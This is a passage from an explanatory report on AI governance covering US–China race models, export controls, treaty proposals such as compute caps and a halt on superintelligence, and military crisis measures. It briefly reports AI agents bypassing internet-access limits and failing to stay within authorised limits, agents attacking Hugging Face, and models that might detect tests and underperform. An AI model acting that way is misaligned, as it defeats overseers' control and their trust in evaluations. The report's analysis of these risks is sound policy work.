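Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his first model, the economies of the United States and China would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but sabotage is each country's best choice regardless of what the other does. He then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of striking first, each of which makes the competition more unstable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play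 can help, though the two studies give their players different options. Root finds a possible route to cooperation only when he adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others.

Neither study measures the size of the shared danger or what governments believe about it, so they cannot show which game the United States and China are playing. Economic theory doesn't always predict a race, although AI companies have clearly not been holding back. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002), the economist Helen Weeds showed that two firms competing for a patent may both wait longer than a single firm would, because each is afraid of starting a race.

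### How the companies have behaved

Rivalry affects what AI companies and governments say. Abraham and colleagues cite Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. Neither example is evidence that anyone has cut safety.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is better evidence. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, where only a team that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. The change also came from a company that presents itself as unusually careful.

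Seven months later, OpenAI showed that a company can stop without waiting for its rivals. It paused training and some other work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed limits on its internet access, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

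OpenAI's decision counts against the idea that competition always overrides caution. But the company had already begun to release GPT-6 Astra that month, and after the summer's breaches the harm no longer fell only on outsiders, because OpenAI had its own reputation and networks to protect. A pause after an incident is also easier to justify than one to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

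The two decisions suggest that rivalry weakens promises of restraint but doesn't make restraint impossible. They are weaker evidence about countries, because both companies are American and a single government could set rules for both. Nobody can observe how careful either company would have been without competitors.

### Keeping a lead

Some American policymakers would rather stay ahead of China than negotiate with it. The best argument for this, which follows from Armstrong and colleagues' model, is that if export controls slow China down, the United States can be careful and still stay ahead. Advanced chips are a good target because they are physical goods that very few companies can make. Ball (2025) judges in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the Biden administration's controls worked reasonably well and seem to have weakened China's ability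 to keep up at the frontier.

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give companies based in China more than a certain amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at the power of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. This is a low threshold, since the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands. The same rule applies to companies from several other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

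The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold also covers access through intermediaries and across linked data centres. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Suppliers also need licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

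The department also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had already decided not to enforce. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the repeal removed a control on exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival that obtains the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

Chip controls are also hard to enforce. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Megaspeed also rents Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Ball describes how, in about two years, smuggling and loopholes turned narrow restrictions on China into an attempt to regulate chips and data centres worldwide. He also thinks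 the controls have pushed China to invest more in its own chips. Once China can make the best chips itself, which he considers inevitable, the controls will stop working.

China could retaliate before then. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule came out, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that China could again restrict rare earth exports, and that a truce covering them expires on 10 January 2027. The dispute has not ended cooperation. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's account of the talks included a promise to work together more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

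Even if the controls work, nothing obliges American companies to use the time they gain to work on safety. They also compete with each other, and a national lead over China does not give Anthropic a lead over OpenAI. A lead that looked permanent could also increase the pressure on China to attack preventively.

Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy avoids some of these problems because it aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. It could do this without China's consent, and China would have less reason to feel cornered. But resilience wouldn't stop another country from building a system it could not control, and it would help only if a well-prepared country could survive the resulting damage.

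### A coalition of allies

The United States could also coordinate with friendly countries first. The supply of advanced chips depends on a few places, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, so a small coalition could make access to chips conditional on safety rules. It could also merge or link its members' research. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this because it reduces the number of competing teams and the enmity between them. In the example above, having two teams instead of five reduces the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent when every team's capabilities are public.

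The Quad, which groups the United States with India, Australia and Japan, may be a first step. When its leaders met in Manila on 17 November 2026, Trump was seeking closer cooperation on AI with the other three countries. He also promoted deals to make them less dependent on any single supplier of critical minerals. This cooperation seems aimed more at competing with China than at making AI safer.

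The coalition's weakness is that the most important rival would be outside it. Two blocs might be more hostile to each other than several separate countries would be. A 42 percent chance of disaster is also still terrible. Allies may resent rules that Washington writes alone. Under the November rule, chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that don't already have a separate approval.

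### National and private rules first

The case for starting with American rules is that most of the important AI companies are in the United States. American companies were responsible for the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, and better American rules might have prevented both without China's help. Other countries can also learn from these rules which precautions work and what they cost.

Ball thinks government regulators would be too slow and proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies that volunteer for oversight. Certified companies would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The bodies could compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards. Ball wants them to oversee whole companies instead of individual models, because models change too quickly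 and some of the most capable are used only inside the company.

Ball would not protect companies from every lawsuit. In April 2025, he wrote that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people online. The breaches of 2026 closely resembled this example, except that they did not involve fraud.

Under his scheme, the least careful companies could decline to join, and an American certifier would have no authority over a Chinese developer. A company might also leave if certification made it lose its lead, much as Anthropic weakened its pledge. National law could make the rules compulsory, but a government that fears falling behind China may not want them to burden its companies heavily. National rules are therefore a good place to begin, especially with precautions that burden companies little, but they become harder to sustain as the burden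 grows.

### Smaller wars

Race models usually treat the leading powers as the only players. Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars could increase the risks of both loss of control and great-power conflict, even if no great power starts them. Such wars can draw great powers into the fighting, and can worsen relations between them by spreading disinformation and causing governments to change patrons. They also give armies a place to test AI weapons, which encourages others to build their own. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

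The link to loss of control is more speculative. A government fighting for survival might deploy an AI system before testing it properly. If it had lost many of its officials and officers, it might let AI systems gather intelligence and make decisions in their place. The confusion of war could make it harder to notice that a system was misbehaving, work out whose it was and stop it. A misaligned system could gain more authority in such a war than anyone would give it in peacetime.

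Each of these effects could be small or go the other way. Commanders usually want predictable weapons, AI might assist officials without replacing them, and better monitoring could make failures easier to see. All the loss-of-control routes depend on very capable AI reaching smaller states or armed groups, for example through open-weight models. Kempkey and colleagues give no probability for this part of their argument. They suggest smaller conflicts might be within a factor of ten of great-power conflict as a source of catastrophic risk, but this is a hypothesis, because they do not estimate the risk from great-power conflict. If they are right, restraint between Washington and Beijing would leave some of the danger in place, although the two governments could reduce it by limiting which AI systems they supply to countries at war.

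## Which international agreements are proposed against loss of control?

Proposals for international agreements against loss of control range from joint scientific reports, which require almost nothing from governments, to a worldwide halt that could last for decades. Stricter agreements would prevent more harm if advanced AI is as dangerous as their supporters believe, but they would also sacrifice more unnecessarily if it isn't.

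### Shared science and testing standards

The mildest proposals set no binding limits on the AI that countries build. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals made since 2023, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that researchers who doubt a treaty is feasible soon usually favour "soft law", meaning voluntary codes, recommendations and technical standards. These researchers would build on existing bodies such as the UN and the G7, because the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI differently and treaties take a long time to negotiate and ratify.

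Shared scientific understanding could help when one government's doubts about the danger are enough to keep both countries racing, as in the worked example above. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis argue that such understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. They recommend several overlapping reports on AI, with different contributors, because states have different priorities. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's Scientific Panel are early examples.

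Standards can be enforced without a treaty. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whether countries enforce agreed standards. To stay certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, so companies would want their governments to join. However, trade rules would not cover AI systems that are still being tested internally, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

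### Red lines

A red line forbids a particular use or behaviour of AI and leaves everything else legal. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The call did not specify the red lines, but its organisers suggested examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human approval.

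Rival governments may find a few prohibitions easier to accept than general oversight. In 1995, for example, states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before these came into wide use. A red line against AI models deceiving people or copying themselves is harder to comply with than a ban on issuing lasers, because such behaviour can emerge from training without anyone intending it. It therefore needs a test for the behaviour and a rule about what happens when a model fails.

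### A treaty that stops development when tests fail

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty based on such tests. It would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. National AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would set this threshold. They would test each model above it at intervals during development, with access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers. If an institute found the risk of loss of control or misuse unacceptable, the government would have to ensure that development paused.

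Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security, risk management and safety culture. Cloud providers would identify their customers and report how much computing power each customer used. Ideally, the treaty would cover both military and civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

A conditional treaty would have relatively few drawbacks if AI turned out to be safe, because developers could go ahead with models that passed its tests. Its weakness is that it depends on those tests. The UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes in a test's wording can significantly change the result. The treaty would stop a model that visibly failed, but it might let through one that detected the test and performed below its ability.

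Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti expects that governments will need convincing evidence of danger before they intervene. He recommends tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that their systems are safe, as other high-risk industries must. They accept that developers cannot yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. If regulators required such an explanation today, no advanced model could pass, and the conditional treaty would amount to a halt.

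Another difficulty is that the most thorough tests require secret information, so each institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other governments would then have to accept the results. China, for example, would have to rely on an American institute to stop an American company, and vice versa.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a looser arrangement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.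 A company can admit evaluators on its own, but it can't slow its rivals, so industry coordination and global cooperation still depend on agreement.

### A cap on training compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that relies less on tests because it limits the compute used to build a model. Countries would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. They would regulate systems above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, for example by requiring outside audits and information security. They would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute these took to build.

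Member states would have to test emergency plans for stopping a training run or withdrawing a dangerous model. They would set up a hotline, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an international agency. That agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

The main advantage of a compute cap is that regulators can apply it before training begins, when nobody can reliably predict the model's capabilities. The small number of chip makers would also make a cap easier to enforce. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and proposals differ widely on where oversight should start. In Scholefield and colleagues' review, the suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

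Miotti's cap covers possession and use as well as development, so taken literally, it would outlaw many models that people already use. Even GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

The most common technical objection is that any fixed cap on training compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a little over four years from now, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. A cap on training also does not cover gains from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

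Miotti proposes that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that regulators may need to revise such thresholds every couple of months. Revisions would work for a while, but if algorithms kept improving, the cap would eventually have to cover computers that millions of people own. A lasting cap therefore seems to require limits on research as well.

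### A halt on the path to superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people have since added their names. Support extends across political camps, but signatories may not accept everything that enforcing a ban would require.

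The most detailed plan for enforcing such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft agreement in 15 articles with commentary. The team calls its numbers best guesses and accepts that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the plan.

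**Purpose and leadership (Articles I to III).** Members would promise not to develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely test an AI for this ability, anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

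An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

This arrangement reflects who leads in AI, but it gives other countries little say. An alternative version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft has a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and most decisions need only a majority. Under the first arrangement's consensus rule, the council could not order a surprise inspection in China or the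 United States, or find either in breach, unless that country agreed.

**Training (Article IV).** The draft sets four rules.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report code, data and expected compute; use only approved techniques; get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
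| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Post-training is further training of an existing model. For models built before the agreement, any new training counts as post-training. The limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could still use these models. The technical body could make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe.

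**Chips (Articles V to VII).** Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility, or declare the facility where it already was. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP and two years for one of 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Monitors would track new chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement. If inspectors couldn't verify how a facility was using its chips, the facility would have to switch them off.

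**Research (Articles VIII and IX).** The agreement would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would either ban each type of restricted research or classify it as controlled, which would let researchers continue under monitoring. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Each country would need an agency to advise researchers and punish violations.

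Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think the threefold annual gain in efficiency leaves no alternative. At that rate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

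They estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Deciding what those people may study would be harder, since a better way to train a model for drug discovery might also improve a general-purpose one. American courts might also object to such restrictions. A 1946 US law makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works.

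**Breaches (Articles X to XIII).** Members would protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum and cancel any contract that stopped them from reporting a violation. A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could use cyberattacks or military force to disable a project aimed at superintelligence inside or outside the coalition, which itself creates a risk of war. The attacking member would have to act proportionately, explain itself in public and stop once the threat ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The technical body would test permitted models to see whether the thresholds needed to change.

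**Changes and withdrawal (Articles XIV and XV).** The agreement would have no end date. The council could amend it by consensus and would hold a review conference every three years. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, other countries could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go beyond anything they could readily find in past treaties. The United States might be reluctant to join because it would have to give up most of its AI industry to leave.

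The halt could end successfully if researchers established a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods would work for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. They think this could take decades.

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes a gradual route to adoption. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips. They would then open secure lines of communication and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. MIRI thinks a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could speed this up.

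The main treaties differ mostly in what triggers a ban and how far it reaches.

| | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Compute cap (Miotti) | Halt (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight starts | At a level set by safety institutes | Above 10²¹ FLOP | Above 10²² FLOP |
| Development must stop | When an institute finds unacceptable risk | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or for any human-level AI | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training |
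| Research | No limits | No limits | Some controlled, some banned |
| Existing large models | Not addressed | Illegal to possess or use above the cap | Legal to run |
| Who decides | National institutes | All members, and later an agency | The United States and China |

### Objections to a halt

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would delay benefits. Their proposal would limit the loss by exempting narrow uses and keeping existing models available, but the general-purpose models it would block might have produced some of the most valuable discoveries. A rough calculation shows that whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the danger. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths, removing a 10 percent chance of extinction would save as many lives, on average, as would be lost in about 13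 years of delay, counting only people alive today. If AI would have prevented only one death in ten, the equivalent delay would be more than 130 years.

Scher and colleagues often use the 10 percent figure and argue that no other field would accept such a risk. But experts disagree about the figure. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put it lower. The calculation also holds only if a halt would remove the danger rather than postpone it.

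Another objection is that rivals would cheat or stay out. Scher and colleagues agree that this would defeat a halt by one country. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They propose making membership the only legal way to get advanced chips, and using sanctions and, as a last resort, force against those who refuse to join. Like export controls, this would work less well as China learned to make its own chips. They admit that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between living with that risk and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

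Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous and every year of delay puts more chips in more places. A halt is also easier to enforce before dangerous models exist, because governments need to control only training, not everything people do with finished models. In August 2025, they thought it unlikely that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That seems less certain now that AI companies use agents in their own research. A halt agreed today might therefore need to restrict how people use existing models, which the draft mostly avoids.

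Critics who see AI as a normal technology would rather make society resilient than restrict development. Scher and colleagues support better defences but doubt that they would be enough. Some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may get powerful AI before hospitals and grid operators have fixed their weaknesses. These are good reasons not to rely on resilience alone. But Scher and colleagues also call it "overwhelmingly likely" that superintelligence would produce at least one catastrophic technology too hard to defend against, and they offer little support for that claim. Resilience would also still help if the agreement failed.

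Some critics fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it, so they recommend narrow powers and transparency. They think the present course is worse, since one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence built by a private company. That comparison assumes that someone could align a superintelligence, which they doubt will happen on the present course. Anyone who expects slower progress may see the treaty's powers as the more immediate danger.

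### An IAEA and an NPT for AI

Many proposals borrow from nuclear governance, which rests on two institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute dates from 1956, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires most of its members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five members that tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons for now but must negotiate towards disarmament.

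Belfield's "IAEA for AI" would be an International AI Agency that grew out of cooperation between the national safety institutes. It would share the benefits of AI and spread research. It would also develop safeguards and check that countries enforced them on their own companies. Each government might inspect data centres, control the release of risky models, and require risk assessments, and eventually approval, before the largest training runs.

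Belfield's "NPT for AI", a Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to accept the agency, which would set and check the rules. A country without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. He expects these institutions to take years or decades to build.

In one respect, AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield notes that the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. AI chips also last only a few years, so a country that lost access to new ones would soon fall behind.

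The comparison fails in other ways. The IAEA can watch for enough plutonium or enriched uranium to make a bomb, an amount that stays roughly constant because it depends on physics, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. Thieves can also copy a finished model, which they can't do with uranium. MIRI considers software much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Belfield admits that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, meant that developers no longer needed huge data centres.

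The NPT has also remained in force despite failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, an AI agreement would have to prevent every such failure.

The biggest difference from the NPT is who would face the strictest rules. The NPT mainly restrains countries that do not yet have the dangerous technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers don't have to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. With AI, loss of control is most likely to begin in the leading countries, where companies train the most capable models. An AI treaty that copied the NPT's exemption would leave out the companies that are most important to cover. The threat to cut off chip imports is also weakest against countries that design or make the chips. A closer precedent might be the arms control treaties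 in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their forces and inspect each other's. MIRI's draft borrows from several of these.

### A single joint project

The last group of proposals would let only one organisation build the most advanced AI. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training runs above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil propose a Multinational AGI Consortium for work above 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would start with a pilot project and gradually absorb other projects. He thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country.

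Cost is one argument for a monopoly. Belfield wrote in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Few companies or countries could afford that alone. A monopoly would also remove the pressure to cut corners that Armstrong and colleagues describe in their race model.

But that model assumes that a team can eliminate the danger by being careful enough. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a joint laboratory could lose control of one just as a company could. Scholefield and colleagues would therefore apply their tests and pauses to an international laboratory too. A monopoly would also give great power to whoever ran it, and rival governments would argue over who that should be.

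Belfield's version would put off that argument by leaving agreements with adversaries until its final phase. Until then, China would face a single American-led project with the combined resources of several countries, and might respond by speeding up its own. MIRI's draft would include China from the start, but its globally monitored project would begin only after researchers had agreed on how to align a superintelligence.

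## Which measures are proposed against great-power war over AI?

Proposals to prevent a war over AI mostly concern what governments and armed forces do to each other, whereas agreements against loss of control mostly limit how companies train AI models. The right measure depends on what might cause the war. Human control of weapons, advance notices and hotlines could keep a crisis from escalating when neither side wants a war, but they would do little to stop a government that had decided to attack before its rival became too strong. To reduce that danger, strategists propose threatening sabotage, preparing to live with a rival's lead, or promising to share the benefits of AI.

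### Keeping a crisis from escalating

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue on AI and national security. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a product of that dialogue, divides a military AI crisis into four phases. First, an AI system fails or a government uses one provocatively. The system then acts, the action causes harm, and the injured state responds. If the response also relies on AI, the cycle can start again.

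There is no accepted way to estimate how likely such a crisis is, so Sisson suggests that the two governments could instead begin with the systems closest to military use, or with those that could cause trouble in the most scenarios. Two other members of the dialogue reply to her. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official until 2023, lists steps for the two governments to explore, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua adds more. The table gives four measures, mostly as Kahl describes them.

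| Measure | Cause of escalation | What a state would do differently | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide on nuclear use | A machine's error leads to a launch | Keep the launch decision with people; keep AI tools out of the rival's nuclear command | Use AI for warning and planning; modernise its arsenal |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Machines on both sides fire before people step in | Require a person to approve any use of weapons in peacetime encounters | Build and deploy autonomous weapons, and use them in war |
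| Notification | A rival mistakes a test for an attack | Announce AI-enabled exercises and share safety lessons afterwards | Hold any exercise; keep code secret |
| Hotlines | Nobody can explain an accident in time | Answer the line; agree how to prove that a message is genuine | Decide what to say and what to believe |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl proposes adding a more demanding promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command. Spies enter military networks to gather intelligence as well as to cause damage, and the network's owner may not be able to tell which an intruder intends. A state that took the promise seriously might therefore have to give up some useful intelligence.

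Sun warns that the human role can shrink to formal approval, with little real opportunity to intervene. He wants states to be able to show that their control is genuine. He doubts that states can separate nuclear from conventional systems, because many missiles, bombers and satellites are used for both. He would rather improve how governments judge, during a crisis, what the activation of a system means.

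The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. It would also limit where, for how long and against which targets other autonomous weapons may operate. These rules are mainly meant to protect the victims of war. Kahl's narrower pledge is better suited to the danger of a flash war because it covers times when American and Chinese forces meet without fighting, such as when a fighter intercepts a patrol plane or one ship shadows another.

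The pledge would be hard to check. Observers can't tell from outside whether a drone carries AI software, let alone whether a person approved its shot. But a state might gain from keeping the pledge even if its rival cheated, since a chain reaction requires automatic fire on both sides. If one side's weapons can't fire without a person's approval, the exchange may stop after the first shot, although that side could lose a ship. The pledge would be hardest to keep in a crisis, when commanders no longer regard an encounter as routine and would most want to switch to automatic fire.

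Notification has a good precedent in the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Satellites can detect such launches, so each side could check the notices against what happened. An exercise with a large drone swarm is also visible, but a test of targeting software may not be. Sun would extend notification to the deployment of new systems and add joint crisis simulations. States can also use notices to deceive. In early 2022, Russia said the forces it had sent to Belarus were taking part in exercises, and some of them then invaded Ukraine.

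*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking to each other. The incident line that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 would be of little use if nobody answered it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

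AI also creates a new problem for hotlines, because software can imitate a leader's voice. Kahl therefore suggests that the two countries agree on ways to verify calls and texts, and promise never to fake each other's messages. Even a genuine caller may lie, for example by claiming that a drone malfunctioned when the attack was deliberate. Kahl also proposes that the countries show each other how they test military AI, without revealing code, which could make an honest explanation easier to believe. A call could not stop a two-minute clash in time, but it might prevent a second clash.

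These measures cost little and do not restrict either side's main weapons, so even governments that distrust each other can accept them more easily than a treaty on AI development.

### Three answers to the fear of falling behind

In the earlier example of two states, A launches a preventive attack because B's AI programme will leave A with nothing next year and B cannot credibly promise otherwise. Each of the three main strategies would change one part of this calculation.

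Under MAIM, B would hold back because it expected A to sabotage its programme, so the shift in power would not happen. Under the Rideout strategy, A would prepare defences to limit how much B's programme weakened A. In the example, peace holds if A's chance of winning a war stays above 60 percent. Under an assurance strategy, B would bind itself to give A more than half of next year's prize, which would also make peace the better choice for A.

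### MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that one state's race for AI dominance endangers its rivals, because the state could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. They therefore expect those rivals to disable the project before it is finished, and they think this expectation already restrains the great powers, much as the prospect of mutual destruction restrained the nuclear powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI.

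The possible attacks fall into five levels of escalation. The first is spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings. The second is covert sabotage, in which hackers or bribed insiders corrupt training data, tamper with a model or make chips fail more often. The third is open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The fourth is physical strikes on data centres or power plants. The fifth is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

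States could still run everyday AI services and compete in business and military technology, but they could not make an unchecked bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues combine this threat with measures to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and with investment in domestic chip-making.

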